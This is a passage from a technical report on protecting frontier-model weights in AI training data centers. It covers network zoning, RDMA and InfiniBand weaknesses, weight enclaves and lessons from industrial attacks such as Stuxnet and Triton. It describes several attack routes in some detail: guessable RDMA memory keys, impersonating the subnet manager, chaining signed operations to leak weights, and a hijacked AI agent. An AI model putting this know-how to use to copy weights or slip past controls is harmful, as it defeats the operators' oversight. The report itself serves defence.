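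The 16,384 ports can together send about 6.6 Pbit/s (million billion bits per second). Manufacturers advertise at most a few terabits per second for their largest firewalls. At 2 Tbit/s each, the example facility would need about 3,300 firewalls, or one for every five accelerators. Advertised speeds also tend to assume simple filtering, and inspecting message contents is slower.

Delay matters too, especially for all-to-all, whose messages can be small. A 16-kilobyte message takes about a third of a microsecond to send at 400 Gbit/s. If a firewall added 10 microseconds, that delay would be about thirty times the sending time. Oracle, which rents out AI clusters, reports that an InfiniBand switch adds about half a microsecond.

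One slow link can delay the whole facility. If a faulty filter cuts one accelerator's port to 100 Gbit/s, sending its 20 GB takes 1.6 seconds instead of 0.4. Its neighbor cannot pass on pieces that have not arrived, so the whole ring slows to the same speed. No copy of the model can start the next step without the complete total, so the other 16,383 accelerators lose up to 1.2 seconds each, or up to about 5.5 accelerator-hours in total per training step.

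In a February 2026 gap analysis, the Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used security standards, including NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, with the needs of a data center that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models. The foundation found that the standards are still useful but were not written with AI training in mind. They are meant for networks where an operator can inspect traffic and enforce rules at certain points, and in accelerator fabrics those points "simply don't exist". The foundation also warns that ordinary monitoring may not keep up with the traffic, and that the cost of lost computing time complicates any decision to isolate a suspect server.

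The foundation's recommended overlay would start from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and record where the fabric needs compensating controls. The foundation's finding is convincing for inspection, since no practical device can read all this traffic. It goes too far on enforcement, because switches and network cards can already reject packets based on their source and group.

### How RDMA bypasses the operating system

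Firewall software on the servers cannot fill the gap, because RDMA traffic does not pass through it. At hundreds of gigabits per second, handling every packet in software would slow training, as *The Life of a Token* explains. RDMA uses software only to set up a connection. If machine B wants to read machine A's memory, the steps are:

1. A program on A registers a region of memory with A's network card and gets a memory key for it.
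2. A and B each create a queue pair, the hardware queues that form one end of a connection. A gives B its queue pair number, the memory key and the address of the region.
3. B's card sends a read request containing these values.
4. A's card checks them and returns the data.

*Noisy Neighbor* (2025) distinguishes the control commands in the first two steps from the data commands that follow. A's processor takes no part in the last two steps, so the request does not pass through a firewall in A's operating system or appear in A's ordinary logs.

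Memory keys provide some protection. According to NVIDIA's InfiniBand security guide, the network card checks the key in hardware, and even an intruder with full control of the server cannot turn off the check. A program cannot read memory that nobody has registered, and a request with the wrong key fails.

However, the keys do not establish who is asking. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) points out that anyone with a valid key and address can read or write the memory without further authentication. The packets also carry these values unencrypted. Xing, Hsu and colleagues, in *Bedrock*, list reasons why an attacker may not even need to intercept them:

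| Value in the request | Why an attacker can guess it |
|---|---|
| Queue pair number | Cards assign the numbers in order |
| Memory key | Some cards add 256 to the previous key, and others use weak randomness |
| Memory address | Operating systems do not randomize the addresses of memory shared over RDMA |
| Packet sequence number | An attacker can try all 16.8 million values in 10 to 23 seconds |

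In *ReDMArk* (2021), Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues used such weaknesses to inject packets, read memory without permission and disrupt connections. *NeVerMore* (2022) showed that a user without administrator rights can inject packets into other users' RDMA connections on the same machine.

In the example facility, an intruder could read all 192 GB of a typical accelerator's memory in about four seconds, if the job has registered all of it. Xing and colleagues warn that an intruder who controls one machine can have another machine read its memory without leaving a trace in the software logs. The intruder still has to get the weights past the bandwidth cap, but security staff may have no record of how they were copied.

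### Does the standard require a division?

ISA/IEC 62443 allows the operator to treat the fabric as one zone, because accelerators working on one job have the same security requirements. They hold the same model, face the same risk of theft and stop together when one fails. The requirements for restricted data flow apply at the zone's boundary, so a single large zone can meet them. Guo and Tomlinson describe a computing zone that is just as broad.

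The objection is that a zone can be consistent on paper and still be too large, since a hijacked server can reach all the others in it. In *Secure the AI Factory*, Huffaker (2026) says companies have built the most expensive "flat network" in their history. Huffaker works for Akamai, which sells segmentation software, but the description fits an undivided training fabric.

Dividing the fabric would protect the model's weights from theft less than the objection suggests. If each copy of the model is spread over 200 accelerators, about three racks hold all the weights. To keep a full copy out of any single zone, the operator would have to make the zones smaller than three racks, and the boundaries would cut through the heaviest traffic.

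Dividing the network into zones would not stop every kind of sabotage. An intruder can send false gradients from a hijacked server through the normal all-reduce, which adds them to the total that every copy of the model receives. No address-based filter would block these messages, because they have the expected sender and size. The operator would have to look for unusual values in the gradients.

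Dividing the network helps most when the cluster runs several jobs at once. A researcher's untested experiment and the main training run have different security requirements, so by the logic of ISA/IEC 62443, they belong in separate zones. Most of the tools for this come from cloud companies, which have to keep rival customers apart on one fabric.

### Partition keys on InfiniBand

On InfiniBand, the operator can divide machines into partitions. Every data packet carries a 16-bit partition key, with 15 bits for the partition's number and one for the sender's membership type. Full members can communicate with every member of the partition, while limited members can communicate only with full members. A central program, the subnet manager, assigns machines to partitions.

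Both the server's network card and the switch next to it enforce the partitions. Oracle makes each server a full member of its customer's partition and a limited member of a default partition that includes the subnet manager. A server can therefore reach the manager and its own customer's machines, but not other customers' machines. NVIDIA recommends the same arrangement. Neither company publishes a measurement of how much this slows the network. The slowdown is probably very small, because the hardware only has to compare a short number.

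Partitions are reliable only if the subnet manager can correctly identify their members. It recognizes each card by a 64-bit identifier, but Oracle discovered that a customer with full control of a server can change it. If two cards have the same identifier, the manager may disable both, so a customer who copies another's identifier can cut that customer off. Oracle now records every identifier in the factory and gives the manager a map of which card belongs at which port. If the wrong card appears, the manager disables only that port.

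An attacker can also impersonate the subnet manager, because partition checks do not apply to the packets that the subnet manager uses to configure the network. A separate management key protects each device against this. Oracle gives every device a different key, changes the keys daily and uses the cards' firmware to block customers' servers from sending these packets.

NVIDIA's guide describes a setting that could undermine this protection. A device that receives a wrong management key reports it to the subnet manager. If the manager does not answer within a set period, the device stops requiring the key so that a replacement manager can take over after a breakdown. An attacker who first disables the manager might use this to reconfigure the network. ISA/IEC 62443 calls for the opposite behavior, "fail close", at zone boundaries. The operator can get this behavior by setting the period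 to zero, so that the device always requires the key.

NVIDIA also sells the settings as ready-made profiles. According to the company's security guide, the keys are access tokens and play no part in encryption, although its article on the profiles describes customers as "cryptographically" separated. The profile for single-owner networks has only a basic configuration, so an AI company that wants partitions between its own jobs should consider one of the cloud profiles.

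Even with all these measures, whoever controls the subnet manager can change every partition. The subnet manager therefore belongs in the management zone, protected by the strictest rules in the facility.

### Virtual networks on Ethernet

Ethernet fabrics can achieve much the same separation with virtual networks. In a design by the equipment maker Juniper, the switch nearest each server enforces the boundary. It looks up which customer a port belongs to, wraps each packet in an outer packet marked with that customer's network number, and sends it across the fabric. The switch at the far end unwraps the packet and delivers it only within the same virtual network. In Juniper's *EVPN/VXLAN GPU Backend Fabric for Multitenancy*, each customer has a separate routing table on these switches.

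The wrapper adds roughly 50 to 70 bytes, or 1% to 2% of a packet that carries 4,096 bytes of data. Juniper's *JVD Test Report Brief* measured performance on servers with NVIDIA H100 accelerators, with and without competing traffic. These results compare runs with the same switch settings:

| Test | Alone | With competing traffic | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-reduce | 390.9 GB/s | 389.9 GB/s | 0.3% slower |
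| All-to-all | 42.1 GB/s | 41.15 GB/s | 2% slower |
| Llama 2 job | 8.15 minutes | 9.55 minutes | 17% longer |
| DLRM job | 2.47 seconds | 3.16 seconds | 28% longer |
| BERT job | 1.98 seconds | 1.86 seconds | 6% shorter |

The collective operations hardly slowed down, but two of the three complete jobs took noticeably longer. The shorter time for BERT suggests that some of the variation is chance. Juniper does not report the same tests without virtual networks, so the figures do not show how the separation itself affects performance. They do suggest that one customer's traffic can still delay another's job.

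The boundary depends on connecting the right server to the right port. In Oracle's Ethernet clusters, each server must authenticate before it can use the fabric, and the switch then assigns the server's port to the correct cluster. An intruder can change that assignment by controlling the switches, but not from a server.

Besides separating customers, switches can check and log RDMA traffic. Xing and colleagues programmed Ethernet switches to check that each RDMA packet enters at the port where its sender belongs, to restrict which memory a client may use, and to log read and write requests. Logging the requests without the data keeps the logs manageable and provides some of the records that RDMA otherwise lacks. The researchers reported native RDMA speed in their tests. At the prices they found, switch capacity cost $2.70 per Gbit/s, compared with $13.80 for programmable network cards. The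 method relies on the switches being trustworthy, and the switches have limited memory for rules.

### Rules on the network card

The operator can also enforce rules on the network card in each server, as long as software on the server cannot change them. NVIDIA's BlueField Astra, announced in January 2026 for its Rubin systems, does this with a separate processor in the server. NVIDIA says this processor connects directly to the training fabric's cards and receives its instructions through its own management port. The cards apply the rules in hardware, so an intruder who takes over the main operating system cannot rewrite them.

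NVIDIA gives no measurements of Astra's overhead. The processor that runs Astra also controls the server's connection to the ordinary Ethernet, so an intruder who compromises it could change the rules on both networks. As with the other methods, the rules do not stop an intruder from misusing a connection that the job needs.

A network card is a weak boundary when several customers share it. In *MTRDMA*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) reproduced an attack in which one customer slows another without sending any forbidden packets. The victim was using four queue pairs to send 91.5 Gbit/s over a 100 Gbit/s link. The attacker, on the same card, then opened 100 queue pairs and sent tiny messages through them. The card has only about 2 MB of fast memory for connection records, so the attacker's records displaced the victim's, and the card had to keep fetching the victim's records from the server.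 The victim's speed fell by 96%, to 3.3 Gbit/s, while more than half of the link's capacity was unused.

The shortage is in the card's memory, so sharing bandwidth fairly does not solve it. The victim still lost 87% to 88% of its speed under two earlier systems that schedule traffic. Wang and colleagues instead limited how many queue pairs each customer can create. In a comparable attack, the limit cut the loss from 94.5% to 0.08%. It added about 36 microseconds to creating each queue pair and had no measurable effect on bandwidth afterwards.

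The check runs inside the customer's own program, so a hostile customer can bypass it, although a cruder limit in the operating system still applies. Wang and colleagues therefore call their system a way to contain resource use, not a security boundary. On the card they tested, the combined limit for all customers has to stay below roughly 50 to 100 queue pairs per port. An accelerator with a direct connection to each of 127 others would exceed that alone, so the method suits small shared jobs better than large training runs.

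The simpler solution is to avoid sharing servers. NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation* recommends giving each server to one customer at a time where possible, and wiping its memory and checking its firmware before the next customer arrives. A company that trains its own models can treat each job as a customer and follow the same advice.

### Separate fabrics

Physical separation is the strongest boundary between two groups of machines. If they have separate switches and no link between them, no configuration error on the fabric can join them. In the ten-zone plan, the training and inference zones have no direct conduit, so giving each its own fabric would not slow either.

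Separate fabrics for training jobs are more restrictive. If the operator splits the example facility into four fabrics of 4,096 accelerators, no job can use more than a quarter of the facility's accelerators, and a job in one fabric cannot use idle accelerators in another. The fabrics may also share a storage or management network, through which an intruder could cross from one to another.

A compromise is to divide the fabric by data hall and allow only limited traffic between halls. Each of the four halls has room for 20 copies of the model. The accelerators can add up the gradients within their hall first, so that the halls exchange only the totals. By the ring formula, each hall then sends:

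2 × (4 − 1)/4 × 2 TB = 3 TB per training step

The accelerators in one hall would send about 82 TB per step in an ordinary all-reduce, but only 3 TB has to cross the boundary. Moving 3 TB in 0.4 seconds still takes 60 Tbit/s, or 30 large firewalls per hall. The facility would need 120 firewalls instead of 3,300.

Filters in the switches would guard these boundaries more cheaply. Each accelerator needs to exchange totals with only three others, one in each of the other halls, so the filters could allow 49,152 pairs of sender and receiver and block the remaining roughly 201 million between halls. An intruder on one server could still reach the other accelerators in the same hall, but only three outside it.

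This design is based on a calculation and has not been tested. The exchange between halls could lengthen every step by up to 0.4 seconds, and mixture-of-experts groups would have to fit within one hall. The job scheduler would also need to update the filters whenever it replaced a failed server, so an intruder who controlled the scheduler could open them. Like separate BMC zones for each hall, the division would limit sabotage more than theft.

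### Encrypted links

Encryption protects data from someone who taps a cable or takes over a switch. Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues warn that an eavesdropper on an RDMA network can read and alter passing packets. If a packet carries program code, altering it lets the attacker run their own code on the receiving machine. Taranov and colleagues propose a version of RDMA that authenticates and encrypts every message.

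The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for encryption between accelerators, and some hardware already supports it inside a rack. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) tested encrypted NVLink on four accelerators. Bandwidth for direct transfers fell by 11% to 18%, and small writes took about four times as long. All-reduce bandwidth fell from 185 to 156 GB/s, a loss of 16%, although the paper gives it as 10%. The delay on small writes is a particular problem for mixture-of-experts models. If encryption reduced the training fabric's bandwidth by the same 16%, the example facility's all-reduce would take about 0.47 seconds instead of 0.4.

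Encryption may need fewer hardware resources than these losses suggest. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that encrypting all of an H100 accelerator's NVLink traffic would take about 3% of its computing power, energy or board space. This figure describes the resources needed, whereas the Blackwell tests measured lost speed.

Ordinary server processors are too slow to encrypt the traffic between servers. In *RoCE BALBOA* (2025), a 16-core server processor could encrypt only a small fraction of the traffic on a 100 Gbit/s link, and the example facility's ports are four times as fast as that link. A custom design on the network card did much better, but the paper reports that the encryption hardware on NVIDIA's BlueField cards also falls short of their full bandwidth. According to *The Computer System Trail* (2026), many RDMA cards include hardware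 encryption such as Google's PSP, which does not use the server's processor. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) moves encryption to programmable switches. These switches handle the unencrypted data, so an intruder who controls one could read it.

Encryption also conflicts with a method of speeding up training. On some InfiniBand networks, the switches add up the gradients passing through them, which reduces the work for the servers. A switch cannot add up gradients that only the accelerators can decrypt, so the operator may have to choose between faster all-reduce and protection from a compromised switch.

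Encrypted links do not help much when a server in an undivided fabric is hijacked, because that server is a legitimate participant and its job has the keys. The SL5 draft proposes encrypting data so that only the accelerator can decrypt it, but current hardware does not fully achieve that. On NVIDIA's Blackwell, the accelerator's memory protection still depends on a secure mode of the server's processor. The draft also acknowledges that current accelerators cannot stop an attacker from stealing data by combining individually approved operations.

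## Can zones keep up with software that changes every day?

Partitions, switch filters and firewall rules all depend on a list of which machines belong in which zone. A plant's engineers can draw up that list once and rely on it for years. In an AI facility, the list changes whenever the scheduler starts a job or replaces a failed server, so a rule can be out of date the day after the security team approves it.

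### What a plant's zone plan assumes

ISA/IEC 62443-2-1 allows for control systems that stay in service for more than twenty years, often with hardware and software that suppliers no longer support. Owners cannot get patches for this equipment, so they have to protect it in other ways, such as by putting a filter in front of it. Old equipment is easier to zone because it keeps sending the same messages to the same addresses, so two weeks of recorded traffic can serve as a baseline.

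Plants also hold back changes they could make. Vardhan and colleagues explain that operators patch rarely because the process has to keep running, the vendor has to revalidate its product, and few patching tools suit OT. A control loop that pauses for an update can spoil the plant's output or become unsafe, so engineers save most changes for a planned outage.

Part 2-1 sets requirements for equipment inventories, change control, zone documentation and patch validation. To replace the controller in the boiler house, an engineer might request the change, and a colleague would check whether the new controller needs any new conduits. Staff would then test it on the bench, install it during the summer shutdown and correct the zone drawing. If the checks and paperwork take two hours per change and staff make ten changes a year in the boiler house, that adds up to 20 hours a year.

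### The pace of an AI facility

Broken hardware alone could overwhelm that procedure. Guo and Tomlinson report daily or hourly failures at the largest facilities. If each failure takes out one server, that would mean between 365 and 8,760 replacements a year. At two hours to record each replacement, the higher figure comes to 17,520 hours, or full-time work for about ten engineers. The example facility is probably nearer the lower figure, which still comes to 730 hours.

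Operators also have to keep up with software changes. Guo and Tomlinson describe rapid development and frequent model updates but don't count releases. As a hypothetical example, if the training software uses 200 outside libraries and each publishes a new version every three months, the operator has to consider more than two updates a day on average.

Jobs start and stop more often than libraries change. More AI clusters now run their programs in containers under Kubernetes, a system that starts, stops and moves them automatically. A container usually gets a new network address each time it starts. AI agents that write and run their own experiments can add many more jobs, because no person has to write the code.

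Guo and Tomlinson conclude that traditional audits, which examine a system at one moment, do not suit facilities that change this often, and they call for automatic logging in real time. The zones may last much longer than the addresses in them. A drawing from January that shows training and inference as separate zones can still be right in June, even if every address on it is out of date.

### How a rule goes stale

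Suppose the main training run uses a server with the address 10.0.7.21. The operator writes a firewall rule that lets this address save and fetch checkpoints in the weights zone, but then the server fails.

| Time | Server at 10.0.7.21 | Server at 10.0.9.40 | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Main training run | Spare | Works as intended |
| 14:00 | Out for repair | Takes over the failed server's work | Blocks the main run from saving checkpoints |
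| 18:00 | Back in service, running a researcher's experiment | Main training run | Also lets the experiment fetch the main run's checkpoints |

Engineers will notice the first error within minutes because the training run can't save its work, but they may never notice the second because nothing stops working.

An engineer who has to restart the run at 14:00 may allow every address in the training zone. That rule will not become outdated, but it gives every experiment in the zone access to the checkpoints. If rules can use only addresses, the operator has to choose between a precise rule that soon becomes wrong and a lasting rule that is too broad.

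### Rules for workloads

The operator can avoid this choice by writing rules for workloads, meaning particular jobs or programs, wherever they run. The NSA's *Network and Environment Pillar*, guidance for the US Department of War, recommends basing access rules on details such as usernames, unique identifiers, tags, labels and namespaces, which are named groups of resources. For the checkpoints, this could work as follows:

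1. The scheduler starts part of the main run on a server, and an identity service gives it a certificate, a signed digital document that names the job and expires within an hour.
2. The job and the checkpoint store show each other their certificates, so that each can verify the other.
3. The store looks up the rule for the main run, which allows it to save new checkpoints and fetch its own.
4. If the job moves, the identity service issues a certificate to the new server and stops renewing the old one.

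At 14:00 the replacement server can save checkpoints immediately. By 18:00 the old certificate has expired, and the experiment has its own certificate, which does not give access to the main run's files.

The identity service also needs evidence that a machine is genuine and unmodified. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for accelerators to prove their identity and the state of their firmware with keys built into the hardware, a process called remote attestation. The accelerators would also authenticate each other before exchanging data, without relying on their host servers.

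New kinds of job create a gap in such rules, because a valid certificate may name a role that no rule mentions. Medam and Quinelato quarantine such a session and raise an alert. They found no requirement for this in the standards they checked, which cover failed logins and unknown traffic but not a successful login with an unknown role.

Identity-based rules have limits on the training fabric. At 400 Gbit/s, one accelerator can send about 12 million 4,096-byte packets per second, too many for a central service to check individually, so the identity check has to happen when the job starts. Partition keys or switch filters can then keep the job's traffic among its own machines. An intruder who hijacks the main run also gets its certificate. One who controls the identity service can issue certificates for any job, so the service needs the same protection as the subnet manager.

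### Rules as code

Thousands of changing rules are too many for engineers to enter by hand. The operator can store them as text files beside the job's program, so that the same automated process tests and deploys both. A file for the main run might contain:

- Workload: main training run
- Destination: checkpoint store
- Permitted: save new checkpoints, fetch checkpoints from the same run
- Expiry: end of the job

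Before the rule takes effect, a test program checks it on a copy of the system. The main run should be able to fetch its own checkpoint, and an experiment that requests the same file should get an error. The NSA recommends managing infrastructure as code and testing connections between programs in a replica of the live environment. It also advises operators to map actual data flows and update the map in near real time, which would show traffic that the rule files don't cover.

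If researchers write the rules for their own programs, they can give themselves access to anything. The zone plan can prevent this by limiting which zones the rules may connect. The ten-zone plan has conduits between 24 of its 45 pairs of zones, so an automatic test can reject any rule that would connect one of the other 21 pairs. Researchers can change the rules within that limit as often as they like, but a new conduit still needs the security team's approval, as it would in a plant.

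The reasons for a rule can also go out of date. Medam and Quinelato propose "policy-version binding", in which every set of rules carries the version number of the risk assessment behind it. If the assessment has changed, the system does not enforce the rules until someone has compared the two. Ordinary change control records who altered a rule and when, but none of the standards they cite requires a link to the risk assessment version. An AI operator would have to decide what happens to jobs that are already running, since suspending their rules could stop a harmless training run.

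### Zero trust

Checking the workload instead of its location is part of a broader approach called zero trust. NIST defined it in 2020 as a set of ideas for making "least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that may already contain an intruder, and IEC has adopted that definition. Least privilege means no more access than the task requires. On a traditional network, users prove who they are at the perimeter, and the machines inside then trust them. Under zero trust, every resource checks each request, including those from the machine next to it.

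Guo and Tomlinson recommend zero trust for AI data centers because firewalls are often inadequate against insiders, stolen passwords and supply chain attacks. They also write that zero trust prevents an attacker who has taken over one component from stealing the model. That claim is too strong, because a training server holds the weights in its accelerators' memory, and an intruder who hijacks it can read them without requesting access from another machine. Zero trust would help keep that intruder away from other servers and from the company's earlier models.

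IEC considers zero trust useful where an owner cannot draw a clear perimeter, as with cloud services. An AI company has several such cases, including researchers who work from home and outside databases that agents query. In these cases, separate identity checks for each service make more sense than a boundary around all of them.

Inside the facility, the case for keeping zones is much stronger. An old pump controller that uses Modbus cannot check certificates, so a device at the zone boundary has to. A bandwidth cap also needs a boundary, because it applies to all outgoing traffic. Zones also limit the damage if the identity service fails. A flaw that made the service accept forged certificates could give an attacker access to every resource at once on a network without boundaries, but in the ten-zone plan the datasets zone would still have no route to the inference servers.

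The two methods work well together at the weights zone. The boundary admits traffic only from the few zones that need access, and the identity check then decides which job may fetch which checkpoint. IEC likewise describes zero trust as an additional layer that does not remove the need for a perimeter, though it cautioned in December 2025 that zero trust's place in the 62443 series was "not yet clear".

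### Slowing the software down

Instead of making the rules faster, an operator can make the most sensitive software slower. The SL5 draft does this in its Weight Enclaves. Everything there is forbidden to run unless the operator has listed it. A change to the training program would go through these steps:

1. A researcher tries the change outside the enclave, in a confined environment with few privileges.
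2. Reviewers test the program at a depth that suits attacks by a state.
3. An authorized signer attaches a cryptographic signature to the approved version.
4. Inside the enclave, the accelerators check the signature before they run the code.

The last check covers even the operator binaries, the small programs that carry out individual calculations on an accelerator. The draft also bans interactive coding environments from the enclaves. Many researchers use these environments to run a few lines of code immediately and decide what to try next.

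Requiring review and signing makes the enclave much more secure than an ordinary cluster. On an ordinary cluster, someone who steals a researcher's password can run a malicious program beside the weights within minutes. In the enclave, the thief would first have to get the program past the reviewers and the signer. The same barrier stops an AI agent hijacked by a hostile web page. This is why experiments that AI models write and run themselves stay outside the enclaves.

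The draft does not estimate how much this slows research. Suppose testing and signing take four hours, and a researcher normally tries eight ideas in an eight-hour day, each based on the result of the last. Only two rounds would now fit into the day. The researcher could still run eight experiments by submitting them together, but none could build on the results of the others. Reviewers could recover some of the lost time by approving a program once and letting researchers vary its settings. Those settings must be simple values, because a setting that accepted code would let researchers run unreviewed code.

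The delay affects some researchers more than others. Someone testing a new training method can often use a small model outside the enclave. But fine-tuning a protected model requires its weights, and so does mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its behavior. Researchers doing this work have to do it inside the enclave or settle for a less capable model that may behave differently.

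If a bug stops the main run and the fix takes four hours to approve, the run's 16,384 accelerators lose a total of 65,536 accelerator-hours. The operator can prepare by signing diagnostic tools in advance and keeping the previous approved version ready to restart.

For a company's most valuable model, this procedure is probably worth the burden, because checking an authorized researcher's identity doesn't reveal whether their new program is malicious. Applying the procedure to every experiment in the building would be hard to justify, because it would delay work that never touches the protected weights and give researchers more reason to look for ways around it.

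### What a signature misses

A file with a valid signature may still be unsafe, because the signer can approve malicious code by mistake. Suppose an operator's build server had downloaded torchtriton, the fake PyTorch component from the 2022 attack that Guo and Tomlinson cite, while assembling a training container. If the container trained a test model normally, reviewers could have passed it and the signer approved it. Every accelerator in the enclave would then have accepted the container with the fake component inside.

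The operator can reduce this risk by recording the expected hash of every package before the build, in addition to using an internal mirror. A fake package with the right name would then fail the hash check. This doesn't help if an intruder corrupted the genuine package before the operator recorded its hash. For components whose supply chain is too risky, the SL5 draft recommends custom development, with the source code, build scripts and tests kept in-house. Few companies could do that for all their software, so they have to choose the parts that matter most. If malicious code still gets into the enclave, the bandwidth cap would slow a theft, but it wouldn't prevent the code from sabotaging training.

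Signed operations can also be harmful when combined. One approved operation might copy numbers from one part of memory to another, a second might compress them, and a third might write out test results. Running them in that order on the weights would put compressed pieces of the model into a results file, even though each operation has a valid signature and an innocent use.

The SL5 draft suggests two defenses against such combinations. The accelerator's firmware could accept operations only in an approved order, or programmers could fuse many operations into one larger program that reviewers check as a whole. The draft leaves open whether either is practical for training, inference and interpretability. Both would probably suit inference best, because a finished model repeats much the same calculations for every answer, while researchers keep changing the calculations they run.

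### Recent changes to the industrial guidance

The 2024 edition of part 2-1 lets owners choose how to meet its requirements, which allows for automation. An operator could reasonably argue that rule files with a full history and recorded test results satisfy the requirement for change control. IEC also grouped the requirements under eight headings and removed those that duplicated a company's general information security program, which should save work for an AI company that already has one.

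However, the edition is still written for plants, where software changes slowly. In its scope, IEC discusses at length what owners should do about software that is too old to patch, while an AI operator's usual problem is software that changes frequently. ISA has since added a technical report, TR62443-2-2, to help owners with what committee co-chair Eric Cosman calls "day-to-day security actions".

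Guidance on virtual systems comes closer to what an AI facility needs. IEC's 2025 specification on internet-connected equipment shows one physical host running virtual machines from several Purdue levels, with gateways that check the requests between them. IEC advises owners to consider protecting functions as well as physical devices, and expects zones and conduits to move closer to the applications that process the data. It also discusses repeatedly checking that a service is authentic and performs as promised, much as remote attestation does for an accelerator. These ideas are not yet requirements. The specification lapses after four years, and the committee is revising other parts of the series to account for the new technology.

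ISA (2025) advises owners to keep real-time control at or near the physical process, and ISA's *Cloud Computing in OT Environments* calls running it in the cloud "inadvisable". Both describe benefits of analyzing data in the cloud. The example facility could send its pumps' vibration readings to a cloud service that predicts breakdowns, while keeping the controller that sets the coolant flow beside the pump. In an earlier report, ISA found that essential functions in the cloud do not meet the requirements of ISA/IEC 62443.

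The same report describes a gap that affects any AI company renting its accelerators. According to ISA, the series does not define the role of a cloud provider, which combines parts of the supplier's, the service provider's and the owner's roles. A provider might update network card firmware overnight, or move a customer's job to servers in another building, without going through the customer's change control. Until the series assigns responsibility for such changes, the contract has to state which ones the provider must announce, who tests them and who can refuse them.

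## What does the record of attacks on industrial plants show about zoning?

Industrial companies have long relied on network boundaries. Five well-documented attacks have tested those boundaries, from the Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, to the sabotage of Polish energy sites in December 2025. In four of them, the attackers reached the control equipment through a route that someone had left open or by taking over the device that enforced the boundary. In the fifth, at Colonial Pipeline, there was no sign that the intruders crossed the boundary, but the company still shut down its pipeline.

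### Files that crossed an air gap

Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, even though an air gap kept attackers from reaching the plant's controllers over the internet. It rewrote the code on industrial controllers and hid the changes from the operators (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011, *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*).

Stuxnet logged its own spread. Virus Bulletin's *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* (2014) reports that a Symantec researcher used these logs to conclude that every infection began outside Natanz. The first victims were five companies that supplied Iranian control systems, according to Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Patient Zero Attack Targets Revealed*.

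Investigators disagree about how the worm traveled from there. Vardhan and colleagues describe USB drives that exploited a flaw in Windows. The malicious code ran as soon as the computer displayed a shortcut's icon, so turning off automatic playback did not stop it. Researchers quoted by Dark Reading doubt that USB drives were the route. *Stuxnet 0.5: The Missing Link* offers another possibility. It shows that one version of the worm infected the project files engineers use to program controllers, which they might then share by email.

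Either way, the air gap did not stop the files that engineers brought in for their work. An isolated AI facility would have the same weakness, because it would still need software, spare parts and disks from outside.

### Stolen logins in Ukraine

On December 23, 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. The companies had firewalls between their business and control networks. According to a *Wired* article reposted by Low (2016), these networks were better protected than some in the United States.

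The attackers emailed documents that installed malware on the business network. They then collected passwords and found the virtual private networks (VPNs), the encrypted connections that staff used to reach the control network. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) finds that the VPNs apparently did not require a second proof of identity, and that the firewall allowed remote administration. The attackers used the stolen logins and the operators' own software to open circuit breakers at at least 27 substations, cutting power for several hours.

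The attackers also made recovery harder by erasing computers and corrupting the firmware of devices that carried commands to the substations. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016) adds that they scheduled the servers' backup power supplies to disconnect. An AI facility's backup batteries would be a similar target, which is a good reason to keep their management software in a separate zone.

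SANS and E-ISAC suggest limiting what each operator's workstation can control. If one workstation can operate only the eastern breakers and another only the western ones, an intruder has to hijack both to black out the whole region. Giving each data hall its own cooling zone applies the same idea.

Some details of the attack are uncertain. The US government team behind CISA's account interviewed staff at six organizations but could not independently review the technical evidence, and SANS and E-ISAC relied mainly on public sources.

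### Safety controllers that accepted new programs

In 2017, attackers targeted the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical refinery with malware called Triton. These controllers shut down the process when conditions become dangerous, so IEC advises owners to put them in their own zone. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) found that the owner had not properly separated the safety network and had left the controllers open to reprogramming.

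E&E News, relying partly on anonymous sources, traced the intrusion to a poorly configured firewall. The firewall let the attackers into the corporate network, and from there they moved to the plant's networks. They compromised at least six safety controllers, but could overwrite only those that staff had left in "program" mode.

The safety controllers prevented a disaster by shutting the process down safely when the altered code failed an internal check. The plant lost more than a week of production. An earlier shutdown in June had given the owner a chance to find the attackers, but the manufacturer's specialists tested the equipment and saw nothing very unusual, and the attackers were still there in August.

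If the controllers had been left in their normal running mode, even an intruder inside the safety zone could not have loaded the new programs. Jeffries and colleagues also recommend an alarm when a controller enters program mode. An AI data center operator could lock a coolant distribution unit's protection settings or server firmware in the same way, and have someone on site unlock them for approved changes.

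After the discovery, the refinery began to require codes sent by text message at login. According to E&E News, the attackers changed the phone numbers on some accounts and captured the codes. The codes added little protection while the attackers could edit the account records. An AI facility's identity service could fail the same way if it ran on the office network.

### The pipeline that stopped itself

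Colonial Pipeline carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. In May 2021 a criminal group got into its business network and installed ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the criminals can demand payment. The company's chief executive, Joseph Blount, told senators that the group had probably got in through an old VPN profile that was not supposed to be in use (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, 2022).

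The investigation found the intrusion only in the business systems. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, and Blount later told the senators that even a "one percent chance" of intruders in the control network justified the shutdown. The outage lasted six days, and nearly 16,000 gas stations ran out of fuel. The company ran small sections by hand, but its engineers decided that repairing the business systems would be quicker than running the whole pipeline that way.

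This case shows that a boundary may not keep a plant running if the owner doubts that it has held, or if the plant needs systems on the other side. CISA and FBI's *Darkside Ransomware* (2021) therefore recommends mapping these dependencies as well as creating zones, conduits and a DMZ. The case doesn't show whether the boundary could have stopped a determined attacker, because there is no evidence that the group tried to cross it.

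An AI company could disconnect its office network for a day to test whether training continues without it. If the training cluster had to stop for six days, the example facility would lose about 2.4 million accelerator-hours.

Figures for the speed of real data thefts are rare, but one senator said that the group in this attack had taken nearly 100 gigabytes in two hours, or about 111 Mbit/s. At that rate, stealing the example model's 2 TB of weights would take 40 hours. With a 1 Mbit/s cap, stealing the 100 gigabytes would have taken more than nine days.

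### When attackers control the firewall

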